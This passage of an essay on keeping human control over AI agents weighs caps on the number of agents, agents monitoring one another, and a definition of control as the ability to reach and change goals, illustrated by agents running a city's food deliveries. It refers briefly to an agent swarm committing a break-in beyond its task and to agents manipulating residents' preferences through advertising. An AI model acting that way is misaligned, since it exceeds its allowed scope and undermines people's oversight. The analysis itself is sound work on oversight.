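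A limit on the number of agents is easier to check than a limit on their aims, but it is a crude way to limit danger. Davenport also mentions the roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Nobody could follow them all, but a computer could check the proof. A single agent with access to a company's bank account might do more damage than all of them. A law limiting the number of agents would also be hard to write, as the Hugging Face case shows, because OpenAI didn't intend those 1,200 agents to form a swarm.

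Davenport could answer that a checked proof doesn't show what else the agents did while producing it. Davenport also doubts that agents can monitor one another, and points out that Google DeepMind's researchers hope they will but call it an unsolved problem. This supports a narrower rule, under which a company could run a large group only if it could show that the agents can't reach anything outside their task, or that somebody can check what they do there. Such a rule would be harder to enforce than a simple maximum group size, but it would forbid the break-in while still allowing the mathematics.

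### Can people stay in control without directing each AI?

Chin and colleagues define control by people's goals, so they treat control over AI systems as only a means to those goals. They point out that a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry. People need to protect their ability to get food, shelter and the other things they care about.

Control requires more than a working control loop and requisite variety. People must also be able to change their goals later, and the goals of the system's parts must fit the overall goal and not conflict with one another.

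Suppose AI agents negotiate all the food deliveries to a city. No resident directs an agent, or even knows how many there are. The residents still control their food supply if they can decide they want more local produce, get it, and later change their minds. They lose control if the agents' bidding repeatedly disrupts deliveries and leaves the shops empty. This can happen without any AI system taking over or being superintelligent. Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control simply because AI disrupts what they depend on. Anyone who looks only for machines seizing power would miss this.

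The main objection is that people might appear to be in control when they aren't. If the agents' advertising has persuaded residents to want whatever is cheapest to deliver, the residents will reach their goals easily. They might also be well fed only because the agents happen to serve them, like the babies in Yampolskiy's example. Control is also relative, since the supermarkets may have it while the farmers who supply them do not.

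The definition partly answers this, because it includes the ability to change goals. Babies fail this test because they can't decide to live differently. The residents can test whether they pass by asking for something the agents weren't set up to provide, such as a month without deliveries from one large supplier. If the system can't do it, or if nobody remembers how to supply the city without the agents, the residents have less control than they thought. It is harder to detect whether the agents have shaped the residents' goals, because the residents would sincerely want the result.

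This approach doesn't replace the others, because people who want to change course must be able to override the systems, and systems that work against the new goal could defeat them. But it helps people decide where human control matters most. Residents need a say before the city closes its last warehouse that can run without the agents, because that decision would be very hard to undo, but nobody needs to approve each delivery, since a late lorry is easy to put right.
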